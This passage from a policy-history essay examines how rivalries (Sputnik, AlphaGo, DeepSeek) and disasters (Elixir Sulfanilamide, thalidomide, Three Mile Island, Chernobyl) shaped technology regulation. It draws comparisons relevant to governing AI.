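The treaty may also have been easy to agree on because the signatories gave up so little. Orbiting bombs were expensive and less accurate than ground-based missiles. The historian Walter McDougall called the treaty "all show and no substance" as a way of keeping weapons out of space. *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security*, published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, points out that the treaty allows conventional weapons in orbit and nuclear missiles that pass through space. Two days before signing it, the Soviet Union successfully tested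 a system for sending warheads part of the way around the earth. McDougall's criticism is fair about the treaty's effect on weapons programmes in 1967, but it underrates the value of banning a weapon before anyone has built an industry or a military command around it.

### AlphaGo and China's plan

In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean master Lee Sedol at the board game Go. In May 2017 it beat China's Ke Jie, then the world champion. The State Council, China's cabinet, completed its *Next Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) on 8 July and released it on 20 July. The plan's goal was to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Two weeks after the release, an article published by the think tank CNAS (2017) suggested that AlphaGo had been China's Sputnik.

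The direct evidence that the Go defeats influenced the plan comes from two professors who had advised the Chinese government. They told the *New York Times* anonymously that the defeats had played a role, and Quartz's *China got a wake-up call on AI* repeated the claim. The professors were in a position to know, but "played a role" could mean anything from causing the plan to supplying an anecdote for it. Later accounts that repeat the claim add no new evidence.

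The match against Ke Jie is unlikely to have prompted the plan, because it came only about six weeks before the finished version. The plan covered almost every use of AI, from speech recognition to the courts and the military, so officials were almost certainly working on it before the match. The defeat of Lee Sedol, more than a year earlier, is a more likely cause.

Other factors may also explain China's AI plan. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) notes that Chinese technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets. Jeffrey Ding, in a report for the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, found evidence that China used American AI strategy as a reference point, and that parts of the plan resembled China's other science and technology plans. Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist, credits the plan with drawing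 in investors, who gave Chinese companies 48% of the world's venture funding for AI in 2017, although half of that year was over before the plan appeared. AlphaGo probably made AI a higher priority for Chinese leaders and may have sped up the plan, but China would very likely have had an AI plan without it.

### DeepSeek and the American reaction

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. It said that R1 performed about as well as leading Western models and had cost far less to develop. According to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, the investor and White House adviser Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". American technology stocks fell sharply on 27 January, and President Trump described the model as a "wake-up call".

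Politicians disagreed about how the country should respond. Senator Chuck Schumer said that Congress needed to invest in AI, according to The Diplomat's *US Tech Companies Embrace AI Arms Race With China* (2025). Leaders of the House committee on China wanted tighter controls on chip exports. Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban trade in AI technology with China and restrict joint research. The Internet Governance Project's *Reporter* (2025) attacked the bill as economic nationalism. The export controls and Hawley's bill were restrictions aimed at holding back China. None of these proposals would have required an American company to test its models or delay a release.

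People even drew opposite conclusions about export controls from the same facts. CFR's *DeepSeek* describes the argument that the controls had failed or backfired, since DeepSeek had managed without the best American chips. Others concluded that the controls needed to be stricter. The Biden administration had been tightening them for years, so the shock mostly gave both sides a new example to support their positions.

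In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan. Its introduction, quoted in The Hill, compares AI to the space race and says that the United States must win again. Trump had ordered the plan on 23 January, after revoking Biden's AI order and four days before the stock market fell, so the decision to promote AI came before the DeepSeek shock. The shock may have sharpened the plan's language about China. Mintz's *DeepSeek's Rise Creates Urgency and Uncertainty* (2025), a law firm's note from that January, suggested that DeepSeek might push the administration away from its hands-off approach, but that did not happen. Congress passed nothing comparable to the laws of 1958.

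### Whether rivalry makes governments accelerate

Sputnik suggests the hypothesis that when a rival demonstrates a capability, a government tends to accelerate its own programme, because limiting its own developers would look like helping the rival. Sputnik is good evidence for this and AlphaGo is moderate evidence. DeepSeek is weak evidence because American policy was already moving towards acceleration.

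Choosing cases by the label "Sputnik moment" also biases the sample. People use the label when they want the government to spend money or compete harder, so a list of such events will include many cases of acceleration. A fair test would start from every case in which one country overtook another in some technology, including the forgotten ones.

The hypothesis would be hard to defend if governments often responded to a rival's success with binding limits on their own developers. It would also be weaker if they accelerated just as much after successes at home, since the rival would then explain little. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is some evidence against the hypothesis on this second point, because Congress funded the bomb programme when the United States had no nuclear rival.

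The agreements of 1963 and 1967 come closest to a counterexample, because the United States and the Soviet Union accepted limits in the middle of a race. By then both could reach orbit, each could watch what the other launched, and neither had much use for the weapons they were banning, none of which was true in October 1957.

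## Thalidomide and the approval of new drugs

Congress responded to Sputnik mostly by spending money on technology, but it responded to two drug disasters with regulation. In 1938, after a medicine had poisoned more than 100 Americans, it gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the power to keep unsafe new drugs off the market. In 1962, after thalidomide had injured thousands of children, nearly all of them in other countries, it greatly extended that power. These two episodes did much to establish the rule that a company needs permission before it sells a new product, a rule some people now want for AI models. Both times, Congress already had a bill before it that had begun as an attempt to solve a different problem.

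### Elixir Sulfanilamide and the 1938 Act

Sulfanilamide was an early drug against bacterial infections, and doctors had prescribed it safely as a tablet or powder. In June 1937 a salesman told the S. E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, that customers in the South wanted a liquid version. According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), the company's chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell but not its toxicity. Elixir Sulfanilamide went on sale in September and killed more than 100 people in 15 states, many of them children with sore throats.

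Selling the elixir was legal because the 1906 law did not require companies to test medicines for safety. The FDA could seize it only because Massengill had called it an "elixir" rather than a "solution". An elixir was supposed to contain alcohol, and this one had none. Nearly all of the FDA's 239 inspectors and chemists searched for it by checking sales slips and questioning doctors, and one inspector found a bottle that a family had left on a patient's grave. They recovered about 234 of the 240 gallons.

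A bill to replace the 1906 law had been in Congress since 12 June 1933. In *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, Cavers called the bill's history "a campaign of attrition". He was a law professor who had helped draft the first version, and he admitted that this made him biased. Drug makers disliked the bill, apple growers feared stricter limits on arsenic residues, and newspapers worried about losing advertising. In five years the *New York Times* put the bill on its front page once, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. The two chambers came close to agreement in 1936, but the bill died when the House voted 190 to 70 against letting the FDA police even health-related advertising. The Senate passed another version in March 1937, and the House had still not acted on it when the elixir went on sale.

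None of the main bills before the disaster would have required companies to get approval before selling a drug. The drafters had worked within the FDA's existing role of catching violations after they happened, and Cavers thought Congress would never have accepted a licensing system. He conceded that the disaster could quite possibly have happened under his bill. After the disaster, the bill's sponsor, Senator Royal Copeland, a physician, introduced a separate measure. It barred companies from selling any drug that experts did not generally recognise as safe, unless the government had found the drug "not unsafe". The Senate passed this without debate, and the House put a similar clause into the main bill. President Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938, 257 days after the first reports of deaths reached the American Medical Association.

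The new clause fits poorly with Birkland's view that focusing events do not create new policies by themselves. Cavers held the deaths "directly responsible" for it. But the political scientist Daniel Carpenter has argued that the FDA already wanted the power to approve drugs, according to an Asterisk review of his book *Reputation and Power*. Both may be right, since officials can want a power but think it hopeless to ask for it. In that case the idea already existed, but the deaths got it into law within nine months, after years in which its supporters could not even get it into the main bill.

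The elixir had less effect on the rest of the Act. Cavers thought there had seldom been reason to doubt that some law would pass, but Junod (2018), in *Commemorating the 80th anniversary*, thought it unclear whether one would have passed without public support. Opponents kept fighting after the deaths and won some concessions. In March 1938 Congress left drug advertising to the Federal Trade Commission, which had weaker penalties. The apple growers then persuaded the House to let any one of more than 80 federal district courts block a regulation, and negotiators had to soften the provision before the bill could pass.

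### How officials used the deaths

Scholars often explain regulation as politicians' response to public anger over a tragedy. Carpenter and Gisela Sin examined this explanation using the case of the 1938 Act in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007). They called the link between new regulatory laws and crises a "commonplace assertion" and noted that it competes with the theory that industries shape regulation for their own benefit.

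In *Reputation and Power*, Carpenter argues that catastrophe alone did not produce American drug law. He says the elixir got limited press coverage at first, partly because most of the victims were African-American men, whom newspapers largely ignored. Public sympathy grew after the Department of Agriculture, then the FDA's parent department, helped write a report that drew attention to the death of a young white girl. According to MDDUS's *Drugs that will take little lives*, the official report on the deaths included a photograph and a letter from a bereaved mother, and presented the poisonings as avoidable if Congress changed the law.

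In an interview for WNYC Studios' *The Life and Times of the FDA*, Carpenter said that the sulfanilamide tragedy did the most to bring about approval before sale. But he also argues that somebody had to turn scattered deaths into a case for a particular law. The FDA and its allies in Congress did this, so the agency acted as a policy entrepreneur for a law that would give it more power.

### Frances Kelsey and the American near miss

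The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide without prescription in 1957, under the name Contergan. Companies eventually sold it in 46 countries. *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany* (Nemec and Olszynko-Gryn, 2021) reports that the drug had harmed some 5,000 children in West Germany and at least 10,000 worldwide by the time Grünenthal withdrew it in November 1961. Many more died before birth.

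The Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States in 1960. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist and physician who had just joined the FDA. She did not know that the drug caused birth defects, but she did not trust the company's safety data. The FDA could not yet require proof that a drug worked, but it could refuse a drug on safety grounds, and Global Health NOW describes how Kelsey used this power to keep asking for more data. Merrell withdrew the application after the birth defects became known.

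Kirk, in a history of the Contergan case, attributes the American escape to stricter law and a central agency as well as to Kelsey's care. The stricter law was the Act of 1938, which was a response to the first disaster and helped prevent a second. A less stubborn reviewer might have approved thalidomide under the same Act, but without it Kelsey could not have held the drug back.

While its application was pending, Merrell gave thalidomide to doctors to try on their patients. About 20,000 Americans took it this way, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. Investigators linked 17 American births to the drug, though that may be an undercount. Thalidomide was thus largely a near miss for the United States, but it had thousands of victims abroad, and Americans could see their photographs.

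### Kefauver's bill and the Washington Post story

Estes Kefauver, a Democratic senator from Tennessee who chaired the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, began hearings on high drug prices in December 1959. He also examined misleading advertising and the weak evidence that many expensive drugs worked. The bill he introduced in 1961 would have required companies to prove that a drug worked and, after three years, to license their patents to competitors.

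The Senate Judiciary Committee removed the patent provision from Kefauver's bill. In June 1962, committee staff, Kennedy administration officials and industry lawyers met without Kefauver and agreed on changes that removed much of the rest. By then thalidomide had been off the German market for about seven months and medical specialists in the United States knew why, but their knowledge did not prevent these changes.

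On 15 July 1962 the *Washington Post* published a front-page story by Morton Mintz about Kelsey, the FDA "heroine" who had kept a dangerous drug off the market. Kefauver's subcommittee had given Mintz the story. Carpenter, quoted in Asterisk, calls it "a carefully timed leak designed to influence the passage of impending legislation". President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in August. Both houses passed a strengthened bill without opposition, and Kennedy signed it on 10 October, 87 days after the story appeared.

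The case that thalidomide opened a decision window is very strong, because a stalled bill gained new strength and passed without an election in between. But advocates of the bill chose the day most Americans heard about the drug. The 87 days therefore measure how fast Congress moved once a policy entrepreneur had publicised the harm, with a bill already waiting, and not how fast it would have reacted to the harm alone.

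The story was also an unusual argument for regulation because the regulator had succeeded. Kelsey's supporters could point to the harm she had prevented and argue that future reviewers should have stronger powers. If she had approved thalidomide, the public would have been angrier, but opponents could have asked why Congress should give more authority to an agency that had just failed.

### What the amendments required

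The Drug Amendments of 1962 (the Kefauver-Harris Amendments) required "substantial evidence" that a new drug was effective, meaning well-controlled studies by qualified experts. The FDA also had to approve a drug before a company could sell it, whereas under the 1938 Act an application took effect automatically if the agency did not object in time. Companies had to report serious side effects. Researchers had to get the consent of people on whom they tested experimental drugs, although doctors could skip this if they judged it impractical or against the patient's interests.

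Requiring proof of efficacy would not by itself have stopped thalidomide, because the drug worked. *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, a review of the drug's history and effects, describes it as a very effective sedative that also relieved nausea. An honest trial would probably have shown that it helped people sleep. Regulators lacked evidence about its effects in pregnancy, and Kelsey could already demand safety evidence under the old law. The efficacy rule came from Kefauver's complaint that patients were paying high prices for drugs of doubtful value.

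The rules on trials were much more closely related to the disaster. Merrell had handed out thalidomide with little supervision, and many patients did not know they were taking an experimental drug. FDA officials drafted provisions with thalidomide in mind, and Kefauver added them to his bill. The patent provision, which was closest to his original purpose, stayed out. Thalidomide therefore helped to pass the parts of his bill that people could connect, even loosely, with dangerous medicines, but not those aimed at prices.

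The amendments also required the FDA to review drugs it had approved since 1938 on safety evidence alone. By 1984 it had finished reviewing 3,443 products and found 1,051 (31%) ineffective.

Both Acts have lasted, though much amended, but they gave the FDA much less control over drugs after they went on sale than before. Nachlis, in *Pockets of Weakness in Strong Institutions*, calls this a "pocket of weakness" in an otherwise powerful agency. From the 1940s to the 1980s, officials repeatedly tried to restrict popular tranquillisers, sedatives and stimulants, and mostly failed. Congress had given the agency its greatest power at the approval stage, when a stricter rule might have stopped the elixir and Kelsey did stop thalidomide.

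### Britain and West Germany

If more harm leads to faster law, West Germany should have acted first and the United States last. The table compares the three countries.

| | United States | Britain | West Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children harmed | 17 known births | Hundreds | About 5,000 |
| Rules before the disaster | Safety review since 1938 | No approval system | Registration, under a law of 1961 |
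| First response | Binding amendments, 1962 | Voluntary committee, 1963 | Binding amendment, 1964 |
| Law requiring proof of safety and efficacy before sale | 1962 | 1968 | 1976, in force 1978 |

Distillers began selling thalidomide in Britain in 1958 as an entirely safe treatment for the discomforts of pregnancy, according to *The health and quality of life of Thalidomide survivors as they age*. British officials worried in the 1950s about what the new National Health Service was paying for drugs, but avoided cost controls that might upset an important export industry, according to *Phenylbutazone (Bute, PBZ, EPZ)*, a history of that anti-inflammatory drug. After thalidomide, the government set up a Committee on Safety of Drugs. Companies promised not to sell a new drug without the committee's approval, and doctors reported suspected side effects to it on yellow cards. The committee could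 not punish a company that broke its promise. Parliament replaced this arrangement with compulsory licences in the Medicines Act of 1968, almost seven years after Distillers stopped selling thalidomide.

West Germany's first national drug law dates from May 1961, a few months before thalidomide was withdrawn. Officials had been drafting it since the 1950s, and Kirk refutes the common belief that it was a response to thalidomide. The law only required companies to register their medicines, as *History*, by the present German regulator, BfArM, confirms. In 1964 parliament required them to submit test results as well. The full approval law came on 24 August 1976, nearly fifteen years after the withdrawal, and took effect in 1978. Thalidomide was not the only reason for it, as Geng (2008) notes in *Die Nachzulassung* that the law also put three European directives into effect, the earliest from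 1965.

Germany's first binding rule came four years before Britain's, so the order in which countries acted depends partly on whether one counts the first binding rule or the full approval law. On either measure, the number of victims does not predict how quickly a country acted. The country with the fewest known victims acted first, and the one with the most took longest to adopt a full approval law.

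Part of the explanation for Germany is political. Nemec and Olszynko-Gryn describe a government that was friendly to industry, and a German drug industry that was second in size only to America's and had come to stand for national recovery after the war. The state also left much of drug regulation to the medical profession. A criminal trial of Grünenthal employees kept the disaster in the news from 1968 to 1970, but the attention did not make regulators much more cautious. Doctors went on using Duogynon, a hormone-based pregnancy test that critics suspected of causing birth defects, until its maker withdrew it in 1981. The United States had banned such tests in 1975.

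Timing probably mattered too. When the story broke in Washington, Kefauver's bill was waiting for a vote. The German parliament had just finished its 1961 drug law after years of work, so the disaster came too late to influence it. Few legislatures want to start again within months, and no one had a replacement ready.

A capable regulator may account for both the small number of American victims and the speed of the American law. The FDA's existing powers kept the number of victims low, and the same agency could then draft amendments and explain them to Congress. Three countries are too few to separate the effect of the regulator from the effect of the harm's size, so the comparison does not show that small harms produce faster laws than large ones. It does count against the idea that a bad enough disaster will produce regulation by itself.

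### Peltzman's criticism

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published a study suggesting that the 1962 amendments were a costly mistake. He used data from the years before the law to estimate how many new drugs companies would have introduced without it, and compared that estimate with the number they did introduce. Companies introduced an average of 42 new chemical entities (drugs with an active ingredient not sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970.

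According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), an admiring profile in a libertarian magazine, he concluded that the amendments had halved the number of new drugs without reducing the share that did not work. He also concluded that they had doubled the cost of developing a drug and, by reducing competition, cost consumers an extra $50 million a year in higher prices. Sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented cost a further $300 million to $400 million a year, by his account. The economist Milton Friedman publicised the findings in *Newsweek*. Other critics complained of a "drug lag", because new medicines often reached patients in Europe first. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, development times grew from a couple of years to most of a decade.

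The findings met an "exceedingly chilly reception" among policy specialists, according to a 1977 essay that the Cato Institute has republished. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (McGuire, Nelson and Spavins, 1975) commented on Peltzman's article in the same journal.

Peltzman's case is weaker because other things also changed around 1962. Thalidomide had made companies and doctors more cautious, and researchers may have already made some of the easier discoveries. Companies in Britain faced no efficacy rule for most of the 1960s. Research there also became less productive, though by less than in the United States, so the amendments probably explain only part of the American decline. Grabowski and Vernon concluded in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* that regulation was a major factor in the rising cost and risk of developing drugs.

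Counting drugs is also a poor way to measure what patients lost. If nearly a third of the older products that the FDA reviewed did not work, some of the missing drugs were no loss. Peltzman found, against this argument, that the share of ineffective drugs was no lower after 1962. But any estimate of the law's net effect on patients also depends on how many disasters it prevented, which nobody can count. Peltzman's evidence that the law reduced the supply of new drugs is much stronger than his evidence that patients were worse off overall.

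The debate continues in *Peltzman Revisited*, where Casey Mulligan found that more companies entered the market and prices fell after the government made it easier to sell generic drugs in 2017. The benefits outweighed some loss of innovation, he found. He also found that approving COVID-19 vaccines faster in 2020 had enormous net benefits.

Congress kept the efficacy rule and dealt with the delays in other ways. In 1992 it began charging drug companies fees to pay for reviews, and the FDA used the money to hire more staff. Asterisk's reviewer writes that the drug lag has since disappeared and that the FDA has recently been the fastest agency in the world at reviewing drugs. The reviewer used to work at the FDA, so is not a neutral source.

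## Three Mile Island and Chernobyl: nuclear accidents and nuclear rules

The drug laws of 1938 and 1962 gave the FDA powers it had lacked. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over regulating nuclear power from the Atomic Energy Commission in 1975, already had most of the powers it needed when the Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979. It could license reactors, write rules for them, inspect them and shut them down. The accident therefore changed a great many regulations but very few statutes.

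### Five days in Pennsylvania

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators failed at one of the two reactors on Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg. The reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve then opened to lower the pressure and stuck open, although an instrument in the control room indicated that it had closed. Cooling water escaped as steam. The operators had no gauge for the water level around the reactor's core, and another reading suggested that the system was too full, so they cut back the emergency water supply. The core overheated and partly melted.

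The Three Mile Island accident released very little radiation and was, at least physically, a near miss. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the two million people in the area received an average extra dose of about 1 millirem, compared with about 6 from a chest X-ray. Government scientists projected roughly one additional fatal cancer among people living within fifty miles. Chauncey Kepford, a chemist who represented an anti-nuclear group, told a House subcommittee that hundreds or thousands of deaths were more likely, but later studies found negligible effects on health.

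The Three Mile Island accident became a national event partly because of *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a near-disaster at a nuclear plant. The film had opened in more than 600 cinemas twelve days before the accident, according to *Three Mile Island* (Walker, 2004), a history by the NRC's historian. In one scene, a physicist warns that a meltdown could make "an area the size of Pennsylvania" permanently uninhabitable.

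The officials in charge also had little idea what was happening, and the public could tell. On the Friday, NRC staff misunderstood a radiation reading and recommended an evacuation, which the state declined to order. Joseph Hendrie, the NRC's chairman, then told Governor Richard Thornburgh, "We really don't know what is going on." Thornburgh advised pregnant women and small children within five miles of the plant to leave. About 3,500 of them did, but in all some 144,000 people living within fifteen miles left home at some point during the crisis.

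Over the weekend, experts feared that a large hydrogen bubble inside the reactor might explode. President Jimmy Carter toured the control room while the bubble was still there. The experts had miscalculated how much oxygen was present, and by Tuesday the bubble was gone. Unlike most disasters, which are over by the time reporters arrive, the accident kept the country in suspense for several days about a possible catastrophe.

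### What the regulator and the industry changed

Carter appointed a commission of twelve people, none of them strongly for or against nuclear power, and gave it six months. John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College, chaired it. The Kemeny Commission took more than 150 depositions and reported on 30 October. It concluded that the equipment was good enough that the accident would have stayed minor if people had not made it worse. It blamed poor training, confusing control rooms and a "mindset" that focused on machinery and neglected the people running it.

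It also found that a valve had stuck open in much the same way at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, but an operator there noticed in time and stopped the leak. Neither the manufacturer nor the NRC had taken effective action to warn other plants. The two incidents are about as close to a controlled comparison as this subject offers. The malfunction led to almost no change while only specialists knew about it, but the whole industry changed after it happened again at Three Mile Island and frightened the country.

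The NRC acted first through orders. In May 1979 it ordered the owners of other reactors of the same make to keep them shut until they had made changes. It kept the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island closed until 1985, and stopped issuing licences while it worked out what to require. It then tightened the licensing of senior operators, made more use of simulators in their training, and required better instruments. It also expanded a programme, begun in 1977, that stationed inspectors permanently at plants.

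Emergency planning was the most contentious change. In August 1980, about seventeen months after the accident, the NRC ruled that it would license no new plant without a satisfactory emergency plan. State and local governments were to prepare for direct exposure to radiation within about ten miles of a plant and for contaminated food within about fifty. Critics in Congress and the industry pointed out that a state could now block a reactor by refusing to write a plan. In July 1979, the Senate had three times narrowly rejected proposals to let the NRC write plans for such states. The critics' concern proved justified on Long Island, where the county and then the state of New York refused to cooperate in planning for the Shoreham plant. Its owner finished building the plant but never put it into commercial service.

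Congress had an opening to do more. Kemeny's panel, the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, thought the existing statute gave the NRC too little direction and suggested that Congress put many of the panel's recommendations into law. Its boldest proposal was to replace the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator, but Carter's advisers opposed this and reported that it had no support among key members of Congress. A proposal to halt new construction permits narrowly failed within Kemeny's panel. Carter settled for replacing Hendrie as NRC chairman and strengthening the chairman's emergency powers.

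Congress passed only modest changes to the law. The NRC had fined the plant's operator, Metropolitan Edison, $155,000. The total would have been $725,000 without a statutory cap. In June 1980 Congress removed the cap and raised the maximum fine for a violation from $5,000 to $100,000.

The industry moved faster than Congress. Within two weeks of the accident, the heads of the nuclear utilities had formed a committee, because they realised that a badly run plant could ruin them all. They created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which opened in January 1980 with a budget of $11 million. INPO sets standards, inspects plants and rates them. It relies on chief executives not wanting to look bad in front of each other, which one scholar called "management by embarrassment". The executives also hoped that INPO would keep the NRC out of their management.

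In 1987 the NRC discovered that operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania routinely slept on duty. It shut the plant for two years, while INPO went beyond embarrassing people and pressed the company's directors into replacing their top executives. The case is good evidence for industry self-policing, but it also suggests that self-policing works best when a regulator can close the plant. American reactors became more reliable overall, producing power 50–60% of the time in the 1970s and about 70% a decade later.

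### Whether the accident stopped nuclear construction

The popular belief that Three Mile Island ended the building of American nuclear plants does not fit the record of orders, which began to fall about five years earlier. Walker gives these figures for reactors ordered by American utilities:

| Period | Reactors ordered |
|---|---|
| 1966–1968 | 68 |
| 1971 | 23 |
| 1972 | 39 |
| 1973 | 44 |
| 1975–1978 (four years) | 11 |

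Nuclear power's prospects worsened after the 1973 oil embargo, though industry executives had reasonably expected the embargo to improve them. Higher fuel prices drained the utilities' cash, inflation made borrowing expensive, and a recession slowed the growth in demand for electricity. Nuclear plants suffered most because they cost the most to build. By late 1975, utilities had postponed 122 of the 191 reactors they had planned or begun, and cancelled nine. In March 1978, a year before the Three Mile Island accident, *Business Week* wrote that the industry might "collapse altogether".

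Hultman and Koomey (2013) calculated that 40% of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the Three Mile Island accident. They argue that the industry was already in serious economic trouble, without denying that fear of accidents put people off new plants.

However, 60% of the cancellations came after the accident. Koomey (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, also noted that no reactor had received a construction permit since 1979. By 1983, according to Power Magazine's *THE BIG PICTURE*, utilities had delayed or cancelled 100 units, nearly 45% of the capacity they had ordered, and had spent about $10 billion on the cancelled projects. An industry leader remarked in the 1980s that any executive who ordered a nuclear plant would have to want to be "certified or committed". Some of the delays and cancellations continued the slump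 that began before the accident, but the NRC's new requirements added significantly to the cost of plants under construction.

In *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, Poberejsky and Gex (2024) make the strongest claim for the accident's importance. They argue that it halted the growth of the American reactor fleet and stifled innovation, and that a larger fleet could have prevented 2.3 million premature deaths. They start from the goal of 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000, which the government forecast in 1973. By 1978, before the accident, the Department of Energy had cut that forecast to 500 at most and perhaps only 200. Blaming the accident for the whole shortfall from 1,000 plants therefore greatly overstates its effect.

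The French record also counts against the popular belief that Three Mile Island caused the collapse in reactor orders. France followed the accident closely and sent observers, then connected about forty reactors to its grid during the 1980s. It had a state-owned utility, little oil or gas, and a government committed to nuclear power. In the United States, the accident probably led to the cancellation of some half-built plants and made a recovery much less likely, but orders had already collapsed before it happened.

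### Why the Exxon Valdez moved Congress further

In *After Disaster*, Birkland (1997) compared the political consequences of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He used congressional hearings and news coverage to measure how much attention events received, and examined what witnesses told Congress afterward, so he could study both whether an event started a discussion and whether it changed the discussion.

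He found that Three Mile Island had fewer concrete results than the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, which ended a fourteen-year deadlock over legislation. The tanker spilled about eleven million gallons of crude oil into Prince William Sound in March 1989, and television viewers could see the blackened beaches and dying seabirds. No one in either chamber voted against the final version of the Oil Pollution Act, which the president signed 512 days after the spill. Among other things, the act required new tankers to have double hulls, which the *Exxon Valdez* had lacked.

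The damage at Three Mile Island was inside a concrete building, and Birkland calls the accident's effects "intangible". People had already taken sides on nuclear power. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader had been campaigning against it since 1972, and the Sierra Club, a large environmental group, had called for a moratorium in 1974. These opponents took the accident as proof that reactors were dangerous. The industry replied that a reactor had suffered about the worst that could happen to it and the public had not been harmed, an argument an oil company could hardly make after a spill had covered a beach.

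Opinion polls fit this account. The share of Americans who approved of building more nuclear plants fell from 69% in July 1977 to 46% a week after the accident. But in a Gallup survey taken at almost the same time, 63% thought it important to build more, and 65% opposed closing the existing ones. Congress could have learned little from these polls about what the public demanded.

Birkland's explanation is persuasive, but the two cases differ in other ways that could account for the result. Supporters of oil-spill legislation had bills to revive, while nuclear critics had no comparable bill that most of Congress could accept. Oil prices were also rising in the spring and summer of 1979, and people were anxious about petrol supplies, so it was a bad time to propose giving up a source of energy. The United States has had only one accident of this kind at a commercial reactor, so there is no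 second case to help separate these causes.

The difference also looks larger in legislation than in changes at the plants. Oil spills needed a statute because the existing law on liability and cleanup was weak and scattered, whereas the NRC could impose most of what it wanted on its own authority, and it did. Counting only major laws would suggest that the accident hardly opened a policy window, because it would leave out changes such as the examinations that reactor operators were retaking in 1981.

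### Sweden's referendum

The Three Mile Island accident led to a national referendum in Sweden, although it had happened on another continent and hurt nobody. Nuclear power had divided Swedish politics for years, and a coalition government had broken up over it in October 1978. The Social Democrats, the largest party, supported nuclear power and had refused a referendum. They agreed to one within a week of the accident, no doubt partly because an election was due in September 1979 and they did not want to fight it over nuclear power.

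Swedes voted on 23 March 1980, five days short of a year after the accident. The ballot offered three options, and all of them involved giving up nuclear power eventually:

- Option 1, which won 18.9%, would let Sweden finish and use twelve reactors before phasing them out.
- Option 2, which won 39.1%, was much the same but added public ownership and more energy conservation.
- Option 3, which won 38.7%, would stop expansion and close the six working reactors within ten years.

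Parliament then set 2010 as the date for closing the last reactor. The Swedish case is better evidence than the American one that the accident opened a window, because the largest party, then in opposition, reversed its position within days and the referendum followed directly. The restriction was unusual because voters had also allowed an expansion, and Sweden doubled its number of working reactors from six to twelve by 1985.

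The phase-out did not last. After Chernobyl, parliament decided to close two reactors early, in the mid-1990s, but later dropped the plan. One reactor closed in 1999 and another in 2005. In 2010, the original deadline for closing every reactor, parliament voted to allow replacements. The referendum had let politicians satisfy a worried public with a deadline thirty years away, when few of them would still be in office.

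### Chernobyl and the two conventions

Three Mile Island did not lead to a treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-affiliated body, revised its safety standards, but they remained voluntary. From 1982, it also sent teams of experts to review nuclear plants when governments invited them.

On 26 April 1986, a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded and burned. About thirty workers and firefighters died within a few months, and the authorities moved some 116,000 people out of the area that year. On 28 April, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected abnormal radiation. The Soviet government had not told other countries about the accident, and admitted it only after the Swedes started asking questions. By then fallout had spread over much of Europe.

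Government experts met at the IAEA in July and drafted two conventions in about four weeks. The agency's members adopted both on 26 September, five months after the explosion. The first requires a country that has a nuclear accident to promptly notify any country the radiation could reach, and to say where and when the accident happened. The second sets out how a country can ask for help and how others can provide it.

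The speed owed a lot to earlier work by IAEA experts, who had published voluntary guidelines on emergency assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985. The drafters therefore already had most of the substance. The Soviet Union was also a long-standing member of the agency. Without such a forum, Western governments would have had to persuade Moscow to attend a conference about its own failure during the Cold War. People who now propose conditions for an international agreement on AI draw heavily on this case.

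The conventions also required very little. They addressed the Soviet Union's silence about the accident, which had angered its neighbours, but not the design and operation of reactors, which had caused it. Governments with large nuclear programmes did not want foreigners deciding how they ran them. A Convention on Nuclear Safety followed only in 1994, and it relies on countries reviewing one another's reports.

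These treaties are binding under international law, but none has a penalty for violations, which makes them weaker than the NRC's rules. In 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that any accident had happened there.

In response to the Chernobyl disaster, the world's nuclear operators founded their own body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators, in 1989. It copied the methods of inspection and peer pressure used by INPO, which the American industry had set up ten years earlier after the near miss at Three Mile Island.

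### Fukushima and the German exit

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The accident received the highest rating on the international scale, the same as Chernobyl's. Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power*, a historical survey, names Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima as three accidents that disrupted the growth of nuclear power.

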